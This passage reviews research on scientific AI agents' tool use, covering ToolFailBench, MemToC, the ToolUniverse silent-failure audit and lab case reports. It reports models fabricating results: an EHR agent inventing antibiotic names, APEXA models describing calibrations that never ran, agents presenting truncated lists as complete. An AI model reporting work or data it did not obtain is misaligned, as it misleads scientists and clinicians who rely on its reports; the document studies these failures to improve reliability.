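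A chemist then examined the GPT-4o agent's mistakes on the specialised tasks and on MMLU. At most one of the 102 mistakes on specialised tasks was a "grounding error", meaning that the agent chose the wrong tool or gave a tool the wrong input. Nearly all the others came from the tools themselves, mainly from wrong predictions by the neural networks. On MMLU, reasoning errors made up over 90% of the 64 mistakes. Typically the agent used a sensible method but got a chemical fact wrong partway through, or finished a correct analysis and then picked the wrong option.

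These counts fit poorly with Wu and colleagues' claim, because a 2024 model chose and used specialised chemistry tools almost without error, and its failures came mostly from the tools themselves. However, most of these tasks had a dedicated tool, and a question about a molecule usually contains the text the tool needs as input. As in ChemToolBench, the agent rarely had to supply an obscure value from memory.

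Trusting memory doesn't explain the exam results either, because a model that relied on its memory would have scored the same with tools as without them. Yu, Baker and colleagues suggest two other causes, though they tested neither. One is "cognitive load": the model has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output all at once, and loses track of the main problem. The other is that a tool's output may be wrong or may conflict with what the model knows.

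### The cost of calling a tool

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) later tested something close to the first explanation. They added the parts of a tool-using agent one at a time and measured accuracy after each step. They used school arithmetic problems and questions that require combining facts from several texts, and added related but useless details to many of them. The table shows the accuracy percentages for GPT-4.1-mini.

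| Version | Arithmetic | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Prompt in tool-calling format, still no tools | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 48.8 | 84.9 |
| Working tools | 76.6 | 86.4 |

On arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini lost 38 points when it had to call a calculator that returned nothing useful, and a working calculator recovered 28 of them. The 38-point drop probably overstates the harm from handling tools, because a calculator like that may also mislead the model. The overall loss of 14 points doesn't have this problem. It wasn't due to the useless details either, since GPT-4.1-mini scored 75% with tools and 93% without them on the original problems.

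School arithmetic requires no specialised knowledge, so this loss of accuracy can occur in any subject. The exam results in *ChemToolAgent* therefore seem less likely to be specific to chemistry. Larger models lost less, with drops of 33 points for Qwen3 4B and 16 for Qwen3 32B. Stronger models may lose nothing, and on SciAgentBench's harder problems GPT-5 solved more tasks with tools than without.

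Results for newer models on medical calculations are mixed. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026, *Medmarks*) ran MedCalc-Bench with and without a calculator and a Python interpreter. With the tools, MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B improved a great deal, OpenAI's gpt-oss models barely changed, and some models got much worse. The team also categorised the regressions, meaning answers that got worse when a model had tools. GPT-5.1 made no tool call in 24 of its 54 regressions. In 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 44, a tool returned the correct value but the model submitted a different one.

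Those 13 cases fit the second reading, but they come from a benchmark of 1,100 questions. Warner and colleagues also used an older OpenAI interface that may discard a model's reasoning between calls, which could explain some of GPT-5.1's regressions.

### ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models prefer their memory to a tool. It has 200 tasks each for finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 150 of each 200, the agent needs a tool, which returns a value the model is unlikely to guess. For example, a model might remember a share price of about $180 while the tool returns $247.83. If the answer contains the remembered price, the model didn't use the result. The other 50 are control questions, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, which a model should answer without a tool.

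Soni gives each failure one of four main labels. "Tool-Skip" means that the model made no valid call on a task that needed one, and "Result-Ignore" that it called the tool but did not use the result. "Output-Fabrication" means that it added invented details, such as dates or statistics, to the tool's result. "Unnecessary-Tool-Use" means that it called a tool on a control question, which did not need one. A simple program and two language models each labelled every response, and the majority decided.

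Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, using tools cleanly on 86.3% of the tasks that needed them. The table gives percentages for some of the others. The first four columns cover the tasks that needed a tool, and the last covers the control questions.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
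| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same total, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored about 41 tool results and Qwen3.6 about five. Qwen3.6 lost most of its points by not calling the tool. Checking answers against the tool's output could help GPT-5.4 Mini but would do almost nothing for Qwen3.6. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B differ even more. Their clean-use scores are within three points of each other, but Qwen2.5 never called a tool on a control question, while Llama called one on 78% of them.

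The models skipped the tool much more often than they ignored its result. Apart from the two Llama models, they skipped it on 12–29% of tasks and ignored its result on 0.7–5.5%. So once these models had a result, they nearly always used it, even though it contradicted what they were likely to remember.

A model may skip a tool for reasons other than trusting its memory. Soni's label also covers refusals and calls that never ran because the model wrote them as ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on almost every control question but was marked as skipping one on a fifth of the tasks that needed it. Confidence in its memory probably doesn't explain that pattern, and badly written calls are a more plausible reason. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools (2026)* found that a model's internal activity can indicate that it needs a tool even when it answers without one. At least some skipping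 therefore seems to be a failure to act on that information.

Soni's finance prompt probably reduced the number of ignored results, because it told the models that the tool's value is the truth, that their training data is out of date, and that they must never substitute a remembered value. Models could add that a value looked odd, but only after reporting it. A model that withheld a suspicious value would therefore count as having ignored the result, although in real work such a value sometimes means that the tool is broken.

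The differences between fields don't match how specialised each field is. Among the 17 models other than the Llamas, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, which is at least as technical. Medicine's rate was also lower than finance's. Soni suggests that models have strong associations with share prices and company values, which compete with the tool. That is plausible, but scoring may also explain part of finance's high rate. These figures come from the program alone, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if it words the value differently. The program and the two language models also agreed least often on finance tasks.

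### Models that trust tools too much

Several experiments found the opposite problem, in which models trust a tool over their own correct memory. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with one whose answer the researchers had made right or wrong. The four models trained to follow instructions adopted the tool's correct answer 86–93% of the time when they had first been wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 6.5–17% of the time when the tool was wrong. Annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

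A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did slightly better, keeping its correct answer 21% of the time. Training could make a model more independent, but one method that raised the share of correct answers Mistral 7B kept by 42 points also made it 28 points less likely to follow a tool that was right.

Agents can be just as deferential when the tool makes predictions. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a neural network that sorts research papers by subject using the citations between them. The network's accuracy ranged from about 30% to 71%, depending on how similar the linked papers were, yet the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the network's 98–99% of the time. The network could also flag papers it had probably misclassified, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call and accepted the label. The 1.5-billion-parameter version agreed with the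 network only 60% of the time, so deference increased with size, at least among these small models. The prompt told the models to consult the tools before answering but did not tell them to accept the result.

An older study seems to contradict this. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had models answer each question once from memory and once with tools, then resolve any conflict between the two answers. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science. GPT-4o chose the answer from memory in 42% of the cases where the tool was right, and the tool's answer in 42% of the cases where its memory was right, so it showed no overall preference.

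The difference may come from how the tool's answer was presented to the models. Cheng and colleagues gave the models a conflict to settle, while in *MemToC* the models received the result of a call they appeared to have made. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same value as a retrieved passage, Qwen2.5 7B repeated wrong values 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. A model's trust in tools can therefore vary with the presentation, and a test with one layout may not predict its behaviour in another.

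### Models trained for one field

If too much knowledge of a subject interferes with tool use, models with extra training in that subject should be most at risk. Warner and colleagues found one apparent case in Baichuan M3, a medical model built from Qwen3 235B. It outscored Qwen3 235B on open-ended medical questions, but it made no tool call in 74 of its 77 regressions on MedCalc-Bench. The team concluded that it seems to have lost the ability to call tools during its medical training.

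This is weak evidence that medical knowledge was the cause. Some general-purpose models, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 Small, also made no tool call in nearly all of their regressions. Baichuan M2, an earlier medical model, made no call in only 17% of its regressions. The figures cover only the answers that got worse, so they don't show how often Baichuan M3 called tools overall.

In *QuantCode Model*, Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on several billion tokens of trading software, and then on about 800 requests paired with working code. The share of trading programs it wrote correctly on the first attempt rose from 28% to 58%. But after training, the model often left out the marker that closes a tool call, so the calls never ran and the agent stalled. The researchers suspect that the long first stage of training, on raw code without conversations,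 made the model forget the format.

They then trained it on examples of an agent using tools. The calls became readable again, but the model solved 16% of about 200 software tasks, or 13% in a second version, compared with 24% for the original. The gap between 24% and 16% could partly be chance, but the result suggests that a model can relearn how to write a call without fully recovering its skill at using tools.

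Training a model to use tools can also damage its general knowledge. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning (2026)*, training small models to use tools cut their accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions from 84% to 67% for Gemma and from 75% to 46% for Qwen3. Models seem to lose whatever their new training leaves out. If so, Baichuan M3's missing tool calls and the trading model's broken ones would be a side effect of how developers train specialised models, not evidence that knowing more medicine or finance makes a model distrust its tools. Developers could reduce these errors by including tool calls in the training data.

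### How the two readings compare

The evidence for the second reading is weaker than that for the first. Researchers have tested the first by supplying the missing knowledge, most clearly with the formulas for medical calculations. An equivalent test of the second would change only what a model remembers and see whether its tool use got worse. The experiments on specialised training come closest, but the training also made the models worse at formatting tool calls.

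Skipped tool calls are the best evidence that models trust their memory instead of their tools. They are common in ToolFailBench, and agents in OmicsBench sometimes wrote gene lists from memory without opening the data. Models rarely override a correct tool result once they have it, but small models are much more likely than large ones to accept a wrong result. The weaker results with specialised tools in InfoMosaic-Bench could come from trusting the tools too little or too much.

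Almost none of this evidence concerns the arguments models pass to tools, where outdated memory could do the most damage. ToolFailBench and *MemToC* test conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's result, but a model that sends MARCH1 to a database that accepts only MARCHF1 makes its error before the tool returns a result. A fair test would compare calls about renamed genes with calls about equally obscure genes that have kept their names. More errors on the renamed genes would point to outdated knowledge, while similar error rates would suggest that the model doesn't know obscure names well.

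## Audits and case reports of scientific agents in use

A tool call can appear to succeed but return incomplete or altered information. To an observer, this silent failure can look just like a mistake by the agent. It can arise in any layer of software between the database and the model.

### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is an open collection of scientific tools for agents, and many of the tools are wrappers around public biology databases. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits some of these wrappers and distinguishes seven places where information can disappear or change meaning. Several involve a database's API, the interface that programs use instead of the website.

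| Where the failure arises | Example |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas, which collects data on where proteins bind to DNA, files the phosphorylated form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| The API lacks a function | The ChIP-Atlas website can compare binding sites between experiments, but the API can't |
| The API returns less than the website | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows each peptide's predicted activity only on its website |
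| No wrapper covers a function of the API | AMPSphere's API gives totals for the whole database, but no ToolUniverse tool requests them |
| The wrapper drops part of the API's reply | ClinVar's API marks which submissions count towards a genetic variant's overall classification, and the wrapper discards the mark |
| The agent can't use the output | The reply is too long for the model's input (no confirmed cases) |
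| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count, but the score is −10 log₁₀(q), so 500 means an estimated false-discovery rate q of 10⁻⁵⁰ |

An AI coding agent first read each database's documentation, release notes and bug reports, and proposed possible failures. A second agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then answered requests designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers rechecked 198 cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 as failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API, 25 in the wrapper, and 11 in the databases themselves or the agent. The researchers could not determine the source of the other three. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, followed by faults in searching, filtering and ranking.

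One of the confirmed failures concerns the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), which has more than 61,000 entries on the structures of molecules and cells. A search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 entries, so if 5,000 match, the agent gets a fifth of them and may present the list as complete. A biologist who wanted to know how many such structures exist would then get a count five times too small, even though the tool and its arguments were right and the call ran. Singh and colleagues noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be cut short.

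Another example involves CIViC, a public database about the effects of genetic changes in tumours. It contains evidence items, each of which summarises a finding from a single source, and assertions, in which curators weigh many items and state an overall conclusion. This distinction can be lost before the record reaches the agent, which might then give a finding from one small study the same weight as a conclusion based on all the evidence. Every statement in its answer would be in the database, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the problem.

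The split between API and wrapper failures is approximate. For example, Singh and colleagues describe the EMDB cap and the CIViC problem as limits of the API but label both as wrapper failures.

### What the audit's numbers leave out

The 91 failures in 198 cases don't mean that 46% of calls to scientific tools fail. Every case tested a failure that Singh and colleagues already suspected, and they chose the 15 databases from a sample of 63 because the documentation pointed to possible failures, although elsewhere they describe the 15 as randomly selected. They warn against treating the proportions as typical.

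The small number of agent errors is even less informative, because only one small model acted as the agent and its test requests came with complete inputs. One request named the function to call, "DisProt_get_entry", and gave the protein's identifier, "DP00086". A biologist would more likely have asked about TP53, the protein's common name, and left the agent to find the function and identifier. That could have led to the kind of error that Claude made with the goat query.

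The seven categories also don't include wrong calls, though at least one occurred. Singh and colleagues asked the agent to find studies on ClinicalTrials.gov with "FDAAA 801 violations", which are breaches of a US law on reporting clinical trials. The agent searched for the whole phrase and found nothing. The correct search term was "FDAAA 801". They recorded this as a misreading of the output, but it is a parameter-filling error. The call was valid but wrong, and a user could take the empty list to mean that nobody had broken the law.

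### Who made the error, and who would notice

Scoring only final answers would count most of the 91 failures as agent errors. That would inflate the apparent effect of specialised knowledge, since a model's knowledge of biology cannot restore a field that a wrapper has dropped. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) injected six kinds of tool failure into clinical tasks that agents could solve. The agents then failed in 32–68% of runs, depending on the model and setup.

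Knowledge can still help an agent notice missing information that it would otherwise have no reason to look for. BV-BRC is a database of bacterial and viral genomes, and its API reports how complete and how contaminated each genome is, but the ToolUniverse wrapper leaves those figures out. A microbiologist would look for them before concluding that a bacterium lacks a gene, because the gene may be in an unsequenced part of the genome.

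Domain knowledge is therefore useful both for filling in the arguments before a call and for judging the result afterwards. Tests that score only the call don't assess the second use. But nobody has measured how many of the 91 failures a specialist, or a model with more knowledge of biology, would have caught. Noticing a problem isn't always enough, since an agent in the Corral experiments submitted a molecule despite seeing that it didn't fit the spectrum.

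### Hospital records and medical searches

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the patient records of Keio University Hospital in Japan. The model had five tools and six tasks about eight past patients with a bloodstream infection, and it ran each task ten times. It never chose the wrong tool, which is unsurprising because there were only five and they were quite different.

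Many of the model's mistakes were in the dates it passed to the tools. When asked to find the white blood cell count closest to the start of treatment, it sometimes searched such a long period that the results exceeded the tool's record limit. At other times it searched only the day treatment started and missed the relevant test. For one patient, it got the answer wrong in five of the ten runs. A clinician on the ward would probably know how often the team tests a patient's blood, which is local domain knowledge, but the record limit is a feature of the software.

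In another case, the antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported that the patient was receiving "CTRX" and "VCM", abbreviations it had copied from an example in its prompt. All eight patients had received vancomycin (VCM), so the invented answer would have looked believable. The researchers found the errors by comparing the model's answers with ones that physicians had extracted by hand. The errors harmed no one because the study used old cases.

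*REFLECTOOL* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example, from a benchmark rather than a clinic, in which a poor query to the right tool led to a wrong answer. The question was whether well-differentiated small hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer, is clinically an early cancer. An agent based on Qwen2 72B correctly chose to search the medical literature, but it searched for the cancer's name and "prognosis" and got papers that didn't answer the question. The agent noticed this but answered "maybe" from general medical knowledge. The correct answer was "no".

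Liao and colleagues gave a second agent, which used the same model, advice drawn from earlier attempts at using each tool. The agent started with the same query, decided the results weren't relevant, added the words "clinically early cancer" and found a paper that answered the question.

The better query required no extra knowledge of liver cancer, because the benchmark's question was the title of the paper and the agent only had to copy more of its wording. The first agent's mistake was to answer from memory after one failed search instead of searching again. A doctor with their own question would not have the title to copy, and might need to know which terms the literature uses.

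### A laboratory that makes X-ray mirrors

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe the most thoroughly documented case. Their agent wrote instructions, called recipes, for a machine that coats glass with alternating layers of carbon and ruthenium a few nanometres thick. The agent ran first on Claude Opus 5 and then on Claude Fable 5.1. It submitted its recipes through 17 tools, and software checked each recipe before the machine ran it.

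| What went wrong | Who or what caught it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's recipe contained a parameter name that the power supply's software rejected | The software, once the recipe was running | An aborted attempt |
| No plasma formed, and an out-of-date reading hid this from the agent | One of the researchers, at the machine | A second aborted attempt |
| The configuration file swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves | One of the researchers, while writing instructions for the agent | None on the real machine |
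| The operator forgot to load the glass | A thickness measurement the same day | A full run on an empty holder |
| Carbon built up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records stated | X-ray measurements | Two failed mirrors |

The first of these was a parameter-filling error, which the automatic check missed because it didn't cover parameter names. Similar errors were even harder to spot. The machine ignored abbreviated parameter names without reporting an error. It also accepted one form of a direct command to a power supply and then discarded it, so whoever sent the command would believe the supply was on.

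The two failed mirrors show that an agent can fill in an argument correctly and still get a bad result. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, of which carbon made up 78.5%. The laboratory's records gave a deposition rate of 0.0403 nanometres per second, so the agent calculated

$$t = \frac{0.785 \times 6.85}{0.0403} \approx 133.4 \text{ seconds}$$

At the actual rate of about 0.053, this produced a carbon layer 7.0 nanometres thick instead of 5.4, and the layer pairs came out about 20% too thick. A recipe a person had written months earlier used almost the same time, 133 seconds, and produced a good mirror. A specialist working from the same records would probably have made the same mistake. After seeing the X-ray results, the agent worked out new rates, and its next two mirrors were within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target.

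Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects in software, equipment and procedure, and attribute none of them to the agent. The list leaves out the agent's decisions, but they criticise several of these separately, including the agent's use of an unsuitable ruthenium rate for the bottom layer even after measurements had shown that the layer was a third too thin. Penkov owns the company that makes the control software, which makes the admissions of faults in the software more credible but also gives him an interest in showing that agents can work with it.

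### A search misled by failed measurements

Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, used an agent based on GPT-5.5 to run experiments with a robot that mixes liquids and measures the shape of droplets. The goal was a mixture of ethanol and detergent with a contact angle (the angle between a droplet's edge and the surface) of 65°. A separate optimisation program proposed each mixture, and a script reported the result to that program.

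Whenever an experiment failed, the script reported an angle of 180°. The program first proposed a mixture with more ethanol than the robot could supply. After the script reported 180° for it, the next eight proposals all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later measurements failed because a slight shift in a backlight disrupted the image analysis. Both were of mixtures close to the best found so far, so the false values steered the search away from the most promising region.

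The experimenter traced the failures to the backlight but didn't tell the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it found that the script should have treated failed measurements as missing data. It proposed a new search that started from the 18 valid results, so the team didn't have to repeat any experiments. The error led to a series of poorly chosen mixtures, and the search never reached 65°.

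A schema check would have accepted the false value of 180°, but specialised knowledge would have helped, because that angle means a droplet doesn't wet the surface at all, which is implausible for a mixture of water and alcohol. On another platform, the operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the same system checked the equipment, found that the installed lamp had only five settings, and used only those.

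### Calibrations that never ran

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 61 tools for processing X-ray data at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in the United States. The agent reaches its language model through the laboratory's own gateway, which sometimes dropped a tool call without reporting it. Models then described a comparison of two calibrations, including a table and file sizes, although no program had run.

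The developers responded with code that blocks an answer if the model wrote a tool call but no tool ran. They don't say how often this happened or whether any scientist relied on a false report. Better knowledge of X-ray physics wouldn't have prevented the problem, since the failure was in the connection between the model and the tools.

Physics matters more in other parts of the same system. The system rejected two calibrations because their geometry was physically impossible, including one with a negative position for the beam centre. In a later step, the agent has to supply a starting crystal structure for a program that adjusts it to fit the data. If the agent chooses a poor structure, the program can report success and return almost the same value it started with. Tripathi and colleagues therefore score only whether the agent completes this step, not whether its answer is accurate.

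### How little field data exist

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. They come from teams that built the systems, and each covers a handful of runs or patients. Researchers have published very little about errors in the everyday use of scientific agents.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* comes closest to giving an error rate from a working laboratory. In this November 2026 report, an agent made 465 tool calls during a series of physical experiments, and automatic checks refused or delayed 12 of its requests. Six were repeats, such as submitting a sample that was already in the queue. The others included conflicting requests for an instrument and an attempt to start before a person had given permission. None of the 12 involved a scientific mistake, but checks like these can't detect such mistakes.

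Liquid-handling robots can also leave errors undetected. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that they will run any valid program, even one that makes no sense as a biological test, and that physical failures may not appear in their logs. A low number of recorded errors may therefore mean only that nobody was checking for other kinds.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that facilities log every tool call with its arguments and result. Estimating error rates from these logs would also require someone with the relevant expertise to check a random sample of the calls that appeared to succeed.
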